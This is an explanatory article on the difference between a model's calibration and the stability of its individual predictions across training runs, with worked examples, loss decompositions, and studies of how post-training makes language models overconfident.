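# Calibration and variability across training runs: why a well-calibrated model can still be unstable under retraining

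## What is the difference between calibration and stability under retraining?

A model that predicts yes-or-no events usually gives each case a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain or a 12% chance that a patient dies within a month. The model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Stability under retraining is a property of the training method. It is high when retraining on another sample of data, or with different random choices, would give the same case much the same prediction. People use the word "confidence" for both properties, but a model can have either without the other.

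*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) illustrates stability with two people from COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants in the United States that is used to study predictions of reoffending. The researchers fitted 100 logistic regressions, simple models that turn a weighted sum of a person's recorded features into a probability. They used the same code and settings each time, but trained each model on a different random resample of the training records. They then applied the models to the two people, whose records they had kept out of training. All 100 models predicted that Individual 1 would reoffend, but only half predicted that Individual 2 would. If a court picked one of these models at random, it would have an even chance of getting either prediction for Individual 2.

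### Procedures, runs and seeds

A *learning procedure* is everything that turns data into a model: the algorithm, its settings, and the collection of the data. A *training run* is one execution of the procedure and produces one model. Many procedures involve random choices, such as the starting weights of a neural network or the order of the training examples. The *seed* is the number that fixes those choices, so training on the same data with the same seed should produce the same model.

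The models a training procedure could have produced depend on which sources of randomness we vary. Cooper and colleagues vary only the training data and keep everything else as fixed as they can. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, keep the data fixed and treat each trained network as one draw from the models that different seeds would produce.

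How much a model's predictions vary depends on what changes between training runs. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) shows this with simulated patients. Miller and Blume trained each kind of model 100 times on 500 cases and measured, for each patient, the width of the interval that holds the middle 95% of the 100 predicted risks. Among patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, logistic regression gave a width of 0.260 when every run had fresh data and zero when only the seed changed, because its fitting routine finds the same best solution every time. A neural network with two hidden layers gave 0.491 with fresh data and 0.137 with new seeds alone. At this sample size, then, the seed produces a little over a quarter of the width that fresh data does, which is less than Miller and Blume suggest when they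 call the two sources comparable for neural networks. Changing the seed still spreads a patient's predicted risk over about 14 percentage points, for reasons unrelated to the patient.

### Rows and columns

It helps to write the predictions of several runs in one table. The numbers here are invented.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.10 | … |
| Run 2 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.12 | … |
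| Run 3 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.09 | … |
| Run 4 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.11 | … |
| *What happened* | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |

To check calibration, we compare the scores in a single row, which come from one run, with the outcomes in the bottom row over many cases. Stability is checked within a single column, by comparing the scores that different runs give the same case. This doesn't require the outcomes, so we can measure stability before they are known. Miller and Blume build the same table with rows and columns swapped, using 10,000 test patients and 100 runs. In practice, an organisation trains one model and deploys it, so it sees only one run's scores.

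### Along a row: calibration

Write $f(x)$ for the probability that a given run predicts for a case with recorded features $x$, and let $Y$ be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The model is calibrated if, for every score $q$ that it gives,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = q) = q.$$

In words: gather all the cases with score $q$, and the event occurs in a fraction $q$ of them. This is a condition on groups. As Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, stress, nobody can check it one forecast at a time; it takes a large and varied set. Their survey reproduces an early check, which Hallenbeck published in 1920, of 123 rain forecasts:

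| Forecast chance of rain | Forecasts | Times it rained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19% | 22 | 4 | 18% |
| 20–29% | 31 | 7 | 23% |
| 30–39% | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| 40–49% | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 50–59% | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| 60–69% | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| 70–79% | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| 80% and above | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The low forecasts fit well. From 40% upwards it rained more often than forecast, by something like ten percentage points.

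The usual one-number summary of such a table is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. In the version for yes-or-no outcomes that *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) sets out, one sorts the predictions into ten bins and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert o_b - e_b \rvert,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$, $n$ the number of all cases, $o_b$ the share in which the event occurred and $e_b$ the average predicted probability. If one places every rain forecast at the middle of its bin, Hallenbeck's table gives an ECE of about 0.05. Other bins would give a somewhat different figure.

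A low ECE needs no skill. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the example of ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and a model that answers "cat, 70%" to every one. Its ECE is zero, and it cannot tell a cat from a toad. For this reason many researchers also report the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, where lower is better. A prediction of 0.7 costs $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it does not, so the cat model scores $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. A model that recognised every cat with certainty would score 0. Both have perfect calibration, and the Brier score separates them. (Silva Filho and colleagues use Brier's original convention, which for yes-or-no outcomes gives numbers twice as large.)

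### Down a column: spread and votes

*Run-to-run spread* is how much the prediction for one fixed case varies over the models that the procedure could produce. One natural measure is the variance,

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[(f_r(x) - \bar f(x))^2\big],$$

where $f_r(x)$ is the prediction of run $r$ and $\bar f(x)$ the average over runs. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.01 for case A in the invented table and about 0.12 for case B. The 95% width that Miller and Blume use serves the same purpose.

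Users often want a label instead of a probability. A *decision threshold* converts the probability to "yes" if it is at or above the threshold and "no" if it is below. The threshold need not be 0.5. Silva Filho and colleagues show that if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, a user with calibrated probabilities does best with a threshold of $4/(4+1) = 0.8$.

For labels, Cooper and colleagues define *self-consistency*: the probability that two independent runs give the same case the same label. If $B$ runs cast $B_1$ votes for "yes" and $B_0$ for "no", the estimate is

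$$\widehat{SC} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

Individual 1, with 100 votes to none, has a self-consistency of 1. Individual 2, with 50 votes to 50, has $1 - 5000/9900$, or about 0.495. With very many runs, the lowest possible value is about 0.5, so a value near 0.5 means the decision is no more consistent than a coin toss. Miller and Blume instead measure the share of pairs that disagree and call it the decision flip rate, which equals one minus self-consistency.

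The *disagreement rate* of two training runs is the fraction of cases they label differently.

Scores can have a wide spread and still give high self-consistency, because a label changes only when the score crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, Case B would keep its label even though its score ranged from 0.35 to 0.64. Miller and Blume found this pattern in data on deaths after heart attacks. Their neural networks' risk estimates were very unstable for the patients at highest risk, yet those patients mostly stayed on the same side of a threshold near 7%. Scores with little spread can also give low self-consistency. The vote on Individual 2 would split the same way whether all 100 scores lay very close to the threshold or ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, so the vote count doesn't show how widely the scores vary.

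### What calibration leaves open

Cooper and colleagues write that calibration concerns how well a model's confidence fits the observed outcome, but "says nothing about the relative confidence in predictions" across the possible models. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) make the same point about medicine in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*. They trained 100 models of ovarian cancer risk, identical except for the training sample, and applied all of them to the same 100 patients. With 400 training cases per model, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned 0.22 on average, and 0.65 for one patient. With 10,000 training cases, the average span shrank to 0.04, but the mean calibration index, on which 0 is perfect, was 0.11 both times. A hundred patients are few for a calibration check, and the training samples came from a synthetic enlargement of real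 records, so the unchanged index deserves little weight.

The calibration score itself can also vary between training runs. *MVC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical models that take in both images and text, ran each setup with three seeds and reported the standard deviation of the ECE. Because ECE summarizes each run in a single number, two runs with equal ECE may still give the same patient quite different risk estimates.

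Since one reads calibration along a row and stability down a column, all four combinations can occur:

- **Calibrated and stable.** The cat model comes close, since every retraining would find nearly the same base rate. Having both properties is therefore no proof of a useful model.
- **Calibrated but unstable.** Every run passes its own calibration check, while the score that a particular person gets depends on the run.
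- **Stable but miscalibrated.** All runs give the same wrong probabilities. Cooper and colleagues note that a procedure can be perfectly self-consistent and wrong about a case every time.
- **Neither.** A flexible model with too little training data may give extreme scores that match no frequency and that jump from run to run.

### Asking one language model several times

Language models can also vary without retraining. A language model usually writes its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from probabilities it computes, so it may give two different answers to the same question. A *decoding seed* controls these draws. The weights, the numbers the model learned in training, don't change. In the runs-by-cases table, all of this variation is within one cell.

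The term "self-consistency" can be confusing here because it also names a method that samples many answers from one language model and keeps the most common one. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the term in that sense. The method's accuracy varied by about one percentage point across five decoding seeds on a fixed set of school mathematics problems. We can't infer anything from that figure about what a retrained model would answer.

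Measuring the effect of retraining alone requires removing the randomness from how the model generates answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) did this with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. It varied only the training seed, which set some of the starting weights and the order of the data, so the remaining spread in overall scores came from training. That spread was roughly twice the ±3.4 percentage points expected from the chance selection of 1,000 test questions. Answers to individual questions can also change without affecting the overall score.

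*When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) tested two training seeds, with five decoding seeds for each. The two trained models differed from each other no more than each varied across its decoding seeds, though two runs are very few for estimating variation between runs. The numbers are this small because of cost. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats repeated training of large language models as too expensive and instead measures variation among the last checkpoints of a single run, which differs from variation across either training seeds or decoding seeds.

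### Uncertainty about the outcome

Suppose that every run gives a certain patient a risk of 0.5, and that this is the patient's true risk. The procedure is perfectly stable for this patient, but the outcome is still uncertain. Statisticians call this uncertainty *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from randomness in the event itself. Barreñada and colleagues note that even under the best possible model, two patients with identical values on every predictor can have different outcomes. *Epistemic* uncertainty is lack of knowledge about what that best model is.

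The border between them runs through the *case-level frequency* $\eta(x)$, the long-run frequency of the outcome among cases with exactly the same recorded features. The expected Brier score of a model splits there:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-Y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-\eta(X))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(X)(1-\eta(X))\big].$$

Silva Filho and colleagues call the term with $f(X)-\eta(X)$ the epistemic loss and the remainder the irreducible loss. The irreducible loss is 0.25 for a case with $\eta(x) = 0.5$ and 0.09 for a case with $\eta(x) = 0.9$. This loss is irreducible only given the recorded features. If a hospital adds a blood test to its records, each patient joins a narrower group and $\eta$ changes. Barreñada and colleagues conclude that truly individual risks do not exist, since a person belongs to any number of groups.

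Run-to-run spread is epistemic uncertainty because better data or a better method could shrink it, though neither could make a fair coin predictable. The even split over Individual 2 is therefore not evidence that this person has a 50% chance of reoffending. People with the same record might reoffend nine times in ten, and training runs with too little data might still produce conflicting predictions. Kirsch and Gal call calibration an aleatoric measure because it compares probabilities with how often things happen. The label fits only loosely, because a model can match the frequencies in every group that shares a score and still be far from $\eta(x)$ for members of the group.

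Spread across runs also doesn't capture all epistemic uncertainty. Cooper and colleagues count two reducible sources of error: variance, which makes runs differ, and statistical bias, which all the runs share because the chosen kind of model cannot fit the truth. Comparing the runs' predictions for one person doesn't reveal this bias. If a hundred models all estimate a person's risk at 0.3 when $\eta(x)$ is 0.6, the spread is zero even though every estimate is wrong.

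## How can a perfectly calibrated model change its answer when retrained?

A calibrated model has to be right on average within each group of cases that share a score, but there may be several equally good ways to group the cases. If chance decides which grouping a training run produces, two runs can both be perfectly calibrated and still give the same person opposite answers. This can happen even with unlimited training data, as a small invented example shows.

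### Two features, one of them used

Suppose each case has two yes-or-no features, A and B, and the four combinations are equally common. The event occurs in 90% of cases with both features, in 50% of cases with only one of them, and in 10% of cases with neither. The learning procedure can use only one feature. A and B predict the event equally well, so the random seed determines which one the model uses, with an even chance of an "A-model" or a "B-model". For each case, the model predicts the event's frequency among cases with the same value of the chosen feature.

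| Type of case | Share of cases | Case-level frequency η | A-model | B-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A only | 25% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B only | 25% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Neither | 25% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Half of the cases with feature A also have B, so the frequency of the event among cases with A is $(0.9+0.5)/2 = 0.7$. Among cases without A, it is $(0.5+0.1)/2 = 0.3$. The A-model's only scores are 0.7 and 0.3, which match these frequencies exactly, so it is perfectly calibrated. The B-model is also calibrated, by the same calculation with A and B swapped.

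With a decision threshold of 0.5, the A-model answers "yes" at a score of 0.7 and "no" at 0.3, and it is wrong 30% of the time in both cases. Even a model that used both features could not make fewer errors. It would be wrong on 10% of the first and last types and on half of the two middle types, whatever it answered there, so its overall error rate would be $(0.1+0.5+0.5+0.1)/4 = 0.3$. The A-model's Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$ at a score of 0.7 and, by symmetry, the same at 0.3. The B-model has the same error rate and Brier score.

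Yet the two models give opposite answers to every case in the middle two rows, which make up half of all cases. Two independent runs end up using the same feature half the time, so their expected disagreement rate is 25%. All of that disagreement is on cases with exactly one feature, which have a self-consistency of 0.5, the minimum, compared with 1 for cases with both features or neither.

Scikit-learn's *DecisionTreeClassifier*, a widely used program for fitting decision trees, works like this. A decision tree splits cases into groups by their features, and the program predicts the fraction of training cases in each final group that had the event. A user can limit the tree to one split. The program shuffles the features before it searches for the best split, so when two splits are equally good, its choice can change from run to run unless the user fixes the seed.

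Exact ties are rare in real data, but chance variation in the sample can have the same effect as the seed. Take 400 training cases, 100 with each combination of features A and B, and suppose the event occurs in 90 of the cases with both features, 53 with A only, 48 with B only and 10 with neither. Feature A separates the outcomes slightly better, so the tree uses A and predicts $143/200 = 0.715$ for cases with it and $58/200 = 0.29$ for the rest. If the 53 and the 48 had been swapped, the tree would have used B. *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) studies this kind of variation, treating the outcomes in a training set as a single draw from the underlying probabilities, where another draw would have been just as valid. The paper illustrates this with three linear classifiers fitted to the same points, with the outcomes redrawn each time. The predicted class of four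 of the points changes between classifiers.

A larger sample would not remove the instability in the two-feature example. The scores would settle at 0.7 and 0.3, but A and B would still have equal chances of coming out ahead. By contrast, the spread of Barreñada and colleagues' ovarian cancer models shrank as the training sample grew.

Neural networks may face similar ties. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes, the networks averaged 71.7% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. Averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 76.9%, so the ten networks cannot all have given the same answers. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the gain to multi-view data, in which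 any of several features can identify the object, and to each network learning only some of those features.

Ordinary test data may not show which option a run has taken. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), language models trained with different seeds performed alike on the kind of sentence they had seen in training. On a new kind, some runs followed a rule about sentence structure, some a rule about word order, and others switched back and forth between the two during training.

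### One person, many groups

For a person with feature A but not B, the A-model predicts 0.7, the frequency of the event among people with A, and the B-model predicts 0.3, its frequency among people without B. Both frequencies are correct, and the person belongs to both groups. In the narrower group of people with A but not B, the frequency is 0.5, which neither model predicts.

Philosophers call the choice between such groups the *reference class problem*. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) illustrates it with the chance that a woman named Alice will die within the next 12 months. One could estimate this from people who share her age and blood pressure, or from people who also share her weight, job or marital status. Each group will generally give a different number. Matching on everything known about her would leave too few people for an estimate.

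A calibration check groups cases by the model's own scores, so it doesn't determine which grouping to use. A retrained model can group the cases differently, and its scores then have to match the observed frequencies only in its own groups.

Errors in opposite directions cancel within a group. The A-model's 0.7 is 0.2 too low for people with both features and 0.2 too high for people with A only. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical example in which a calibrated model assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group made up of one subgroup where everyone has cancer and another where 20% do. (This works if the subgroups are equally large.) The paper also constructs a calibrated model that has the best possible accuracy but gives the wrong probability for every case. The A-model is another example, since its error rate is the lowest possible and its score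 is off by 0.2 for all four types.

### Small shifts near a threshold

Labels can also flip when the probabilities hardly change. Suppose the four frequencies in the two-feature example were closer together, at 0.52 for cases with both features, 0.50 for cases with either one alone and 0.48 for cases with neither. The A-model and the B-model would then each predict 0.51 or 0.49. Both would still be exactly calibrated, and with a threshold of 0.5 they would still give opposite labels to half of all cases, but their predicted probabilities for those cases would differ by only 0.02, compared with 0.4 before.

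*Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and du Pin Calmon, 2022) uses scores of 0.49 and 0.51 to argue that counting conflicting labels can overstate how much models differ, and proposes measuring the spread of the scores instead. The spread is the better measure for someone who wants to know the risk, since 0.49 and 0.51 are practically the same forecast. But for a person who gets a loan from one model and a refusal from the other, the conflict is as real as it would be with scores of 0.7 and 0.3. The remedy differs because scores of 0.7 and 0.3 are different estimates of the risk, which better use of the features would help to resolve. When the scores are 0.51 and 0.49, both models put the risk close to even, and the conflict comes from applying a cutoff to a continuous score.

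With a threshold of 0.8, by contrast, the original A-model and B-model both answer "no" for everyone, even people with both features, whose true frequency of 0.9 is above the threshold.

### How far calibration limits disagreement

The Brier score makes it possible to say how different two calibrated models can be. Let $c(q)$ be the fraction of cases with score $q$ in which the event occurs. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, split the expected Brier score into three parts:

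$$\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(f-c)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c-\eta)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\eta(1-\eta)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

The *calibration loss* is zero for a calibrated model, because $c$ and $f$ are then equal. The *grouping loss* is the error that remains when a model gives one score to cases whose case-level frequencies differ. It equals the variance of η among cases with the same score, averaged over all scores. The first two terms together make up the epistemic loss of the previous section. (Some authors, as in *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025), instead add the last two together and call the sum refinement error.)

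In the two-feature example, every score differs from η by 0.2, so the grouping loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The irreducible loss is $(0.09+0.25+0.25+0.09)/4 = 0.17$. They add up to 0.21, which matches the Brier score calculated earlier.

The derivation that follows is original here, though each step is standard. Fix one case $x$ and look at its predictions over all the models that the procedure could produce. Their average squared distance from η splits into the variance between runs and the error of their mean:

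$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[(f_r(x)-\eta(x))^2\big] = V(x) + \big(\bar f(x)-\eta(x)\big)^2.$$

For two independent runs $r$ and $s$, the expected squared difference between their predictions is $2V(x)$, because the variance of a difference between independent quantities is the sum of their variances. The last term above cannot be negative, so $V(x)$ is at most the left-hand side. Averaging over all cases gives

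$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_r(X)-f_s(X))^2\big] \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_r(X)-\eta(X))^2\big] = 2G,$$

where $G$ is the grouping loss of a calibrated run, averaged over runs. If the runs are not perfectly calibrated, their average calibration loss adds to $G$.

The limit in the example is therefore 0.08. The A-model and the B-model differ by 0.4 on half of the cases, so their average squared difference is $0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.08$. Two independent runs produce the same model half the time, so their expected squared difference is 0.04. This is below the limit because only half of the grouping loss comes from variation between runs. The other half comes from errors that all runs share, since both models predict 0.7 for cases with a true frequency of 0.9 and 0.3 for cases with a true frequency of 0.1.

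Calibration in fact allows a tighter limit. Write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of η over all cases. A calibrated run's scores have variance $\sigma^2$ minus that run's grouping loss, and their covariance with η is the same number. The mean prediction $\bar f$ then has covariance $\sigma^2 - G$ with η. Because no correlation can exceed 1, the variance of $\bar f$ is at least $(\sigma^2-G)^2/\sigma^2$. Whatever remains of the runs' average variance is run-to-run spread, and doubling it gives

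$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_r(X)-f_s(X))^2\big] \;\le\; 2G\left(1-\frac{G}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma^2 = (0.4^2+0+0+0.4^2)/4 = 0.08$, and the limit is $2 \times 0.04 \times 0.5 = 0.04$, which equals the expected squared difference between two independent runs. The right-hand side is largest when $G$ is half of $\sigma^2$, as it is here, so no calibrated procedure could have a larger expected squared difference on these four types of case.

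The tighter limit is zero at both extremes. If $G = 0$, every run predicts η itself, so the runs agree. If $G = \sigma^2$, the model gives everyone the same score, which must be the overall rate if the model is calibrated. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example of the second case, in which two equally common groups have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 and the model gives everyone 0.5. Its grouping loss is 0.16, four times that of the A-model, yet a procedure that always predicts the overall rate would give the same 0.5 on every retraining. A model with a large grouping loss can therefore be unstable but need not be.

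The nearest published relative of these limits is in Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, who also measure disagreement by the expected squared difference. They compare two models with their own average. If the average has a much lower error than the two models, the models must disagree, and if it has nearly the same error, they must nearly agree:

$$D(f_1,f_2) = 2\big(\text{MSE}(f_1)+\text{MSE}(f_2)-2\,\text{MSE}(\bar f)\big).$$

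MSE, the mean squared error, is the Brier score when outcomes are 0 or 1. The average of the A-model and the B-model scores 0.19, so $D = 2(0.21+0.21-0.38) = 0.08$, as before. Eaton and colleagues also mention a cruder method that compares each model with the outcomes, and note that it rarely helps because few outcomes are nearly predictable. In the example, it would show only that independent runs differ by at most $2 \times 0.21 = 0.42$. Comparing the models with η instead leaves out the irreducible loss, which affects every run equally.

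All these limits apply to probabilities. They imply that two runs can give scores that differ by $d$ or more for at most a fraction $2G/d^2$ of cases. In the squeezed example, where $G = 0.0001$, scores can differ by 0.1 or more for at most 2% of cases. The limits don't restrict labels in this way, and in that example the labels conflict for half of all cases when one run uses A and the other uses B.

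### Where the instability can come from

A calibrated procedure can thus give unstable probabilities only where its models fail to use differences between cases that are predictable from the recorded features. Those features are the only information available to any run.

A model can fail to distinguish cases even if it ignores no features. If its weights are poorly estimated, cases with different outcome frequencies can get the same score by accident. The model can still pass a calibration check, but training it on another sample would give it different weights, and a different set of cases would be wrongly grouped under the same score.

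Nobody can calculate the grouping loss of a real model directly, because η is unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate part of it by taking cases with similar scores, dividing them by their features and comparing how often the event occurs in each part. In the two-feature example, dividing the A-model's 0.7 group by feature B would give frequencies of 0.9 and 0.5 and recover the whole loss. A less informative division would recover only some of it, so the method gives a lower bound on the loss.

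The study tested 15 image classifiers and found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. Most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which shows some of the same kinds of object as paintings, toys or origami. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had no detectable grouping loss on the five topics it had been trained on, but a clear loss on five new ones. This suggests that calibrated models have more room to be unstable on unfamiliar data. The evidence is indirect, because the study used ready-made models and measured grouping loss, not changes under retraining. The measured loss is also only a minimum, so a low value cannot show that a model is stable.

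Eaton and colleagues give a way to limit how much two retrained models can disagree. The average of two decision trees is itself a tree, at most twice as deep. So if doubling the depth would hardly reduce the error, the average cannot be much better than the two trees, and the two trees must nearly agree. In the example, one question gives a Brier score of 0.21 and two questions give 0.17, which limits the squared difference between any two of the best one-question trees to $4 \times 0.04 = 0.16$. A similar argument holds for neural networks of doubled size. Both arguments assume that training finds nearly the best model of its size, which is hard to guarantee for networks. However, how the error falls with size can be measured on held-out data.

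The obvious remedy is to train a model that makes finer distinctions. According to *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021), the work that introduced grouping loss recommended training a new model to reduce it. Roth and colleagues likewise trace conflicts between equally accurate models to limits on the kind of model allowed. They show that when two models differ substantially on many cases, the data can be used to prove at least one of them wrong and improve it, though the improved model may be of a different kind.

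However, finer distinctions need enough data. In a small example from *Random Forest Calibration* (2025), a tree without splits has a calibration loss of 0 and a grouping loss of 0.15. A tree with more splits lowers the grouping loss to 0.12 but raises the calibration loss to 0.29, because it estimates probabilities from very few training cases. The sum of the two losses rises from 0.15 to 0.41, so the general limit allows more disagreement. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports a consistent result on medical tasks, where models with more capacity gave fewer conflicting predictions when the added capacity also improved accuracy.

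In the two-feature example, a procedure allowed to use both features would predict close to 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 for the four types on every run with a large sample. The grouping loss would vanish and the Brier score would fall to 0.17, but the error rate would stay at 30%. The predictions for the two middle types would now be close to the threshold of 0.5. With 100 training cases of a type, the standard error of such an estimate is 0.05, so a new sample could still change the answer for either type from "yes" to "no". More data would bring the estimates closer to 0.5, but they could still fall on either side of it.

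## How can all retrained models agree and still be miscalibrated?

Retrained models agree when nothing that changes between runs affects their predictions. The models can still be miscalibrated if the error comes from something all the runs share, such as the training data, the kind of model or the training objective.

Suppose we change the two-feature example so that the procedure always uses feature A instead of choosing between A and B at random. Suppose also that the resulting model's predictions are too extreme, so it outputs 0.95 where the original A-model output 0.7, and 0.05 where the original output 0.3.

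| Cases | Share of cases | How often the event occurs | Prediction in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| With A | 50% | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Without A | 50% | 0.3 | 0.05 |

Each case gets the same score in every run, so the run-to-run spread is zero and self-consistency is 1. But each score is 0.25 away from the frequency it should match, so the ECE is 0.25. The calibration loss, $0.25^2 = 0.0625$, raises the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.2725.

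With a threshold of 0.5, the new procedure's labels are the same as the A-model's, and 30% of them are wrong. A threshold of 0.8 suits a user who assigns a loss of 4 to a false alarm and 1 to a miss. At this threshold, the exaggeration changes the labels. The A-model predicts "no" for everyone, while every model retrained with the new procedure predicts "yes" for all cases with A. Each "yes" has an expected loss of $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$, compared with 0.7 for a "no".

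### Variance and shared error

Comparing runs shows the variance $V(x)$ from the previous section, but not the squared *bias*, $(\bar f(x)-\eta(x))^2$. For a case with A but not B, the exaggerating procedure has zero variance and a squared bias of $(0.95-0.5)^2 = 0.2025$.

Miller and Blume's logistic regressions did not vary with the seed because the *loss* for this kind of model is convex, or bowl-shaped. The loss is a number that measures how badly a model fits the training data. When the bowl has a single lowest point, training reaches it from every starting point, even if the best model fits badly.

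For example, suppose equal numbers of patients have zero, one or two risk factors, and the event occurs in 10%, 10% and 70% of these groups. Logistic regression on the number of risk factors has to raise the log-odds by the same amount for each factor. With unlimited data, it predicts about 0.04, 0.22 and 0.64. The average prediction is correct, at 0.3, but the prediction for patients with one risk factor is more than twice their true risk. Changing the seed wouldn't change these predictions, and neither would collecting new data if the sample were large enough.

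Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, call this kind of bias *approximation error*, because the chosen kind of model cannot represent the truth. A large neural network can represent almost anything, but it may still have *estimation bias*, which comes from limited data and from regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting noise. They illustrate this by fitting a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different seeds, to a simulated curve that is hard to learn on the left, where the data have almost no noise. The networks all missed the curve there in the same way, so their spread was small, and the ensemble's estimate of the noise in the data included the error.

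Comparing models trained with different seeds also misses part of the variance. When Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on 20 resampled datasets with 10 starting points each, the total variation was larger than the deep ensemble's spread. How much is missed depends on the setting. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), randomness in training appeared to account for most of the epistemic uncertainty, but for Miller and Blume's simulated patients, new data mattered far more than new seeds.

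### Training that makes every run overconfident

Miscalibration can recur from seed to seed in real training. In *Phases of Uncertainty*, Durai (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text for 3,000 steps with each of five seeds, then measured calibration on similar text and on news articles. In all five runs, the model became more confident and less well calibrated between the first half of training and the next phase. The average ECE rose from 0.0049 to 0.0058 on Wikipedia text and from 0.033 to 0.040 on news.

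Durai chose the phase boundaries from the confidence curve, which partly accounts for the rise in confidence but not for the rise in calibration error. On Wikipedia text the change is less than a tenth of a percentage point and hardly matters in practice. The news result is a better example of stable miscalibration, because the ECE was about 0.040 and varied by only about 0.001 between seeds. Similar ECEs don't show that the runs gave individual words the same probabilities.

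Larger effects appear in *post-training*, the stage in which developers turn a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) both review earlier work and report that models are fairly well calibrated before this stage and less so after it.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trace the change to the training objective. A small calculation shows the idea. Take a set of yes-or-no questions that a model cannot tell apart, where "yes" is correct for 70%, and let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to "yes". Training to predict the data, which includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers, minimises the average log loss,

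$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$, the calibrated value. Reinforcement learning instead rewards correct answers. A model that answers "yes" with probability $q$ earns an average reward of

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The objective therefore pushes the probability of the likelier answer towards certainty, whatever the seed. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, has a similar effect. It widens the gap between the two answers and doesn't require the probability of either to match a frequency.

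To test this, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three ways on the same data for 1,600 steps each. They measured confidence by the probability of the chosen label or, for open questions, by the probability that the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The averages over seven benchmarks were:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 |
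| After more reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 |

According to the abstract, reinforcement learning and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but the ECE fell slightly in both cases. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence about how to repair overconfidence than about what causes it. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the starting model's average confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of ten equal groups of answers, while accuracy in those groups ranged from 65% to nearly 100%. After supervised fine-tuning, the least confident group had an average confidence of 0.61 and an accuracy of 58%.

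In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence on the cause, because they start from a model before any post-training. They put 22,267 factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B and to three successive versions of it from an open post-training project. They counted an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The last column below is calculated from their percentages.

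| Stage | Confident answers, share of all | Confident and wrong | Wrong among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 6.8% | 63 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4% | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 24.1% | 621 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 28.5% | 852 | 13% |

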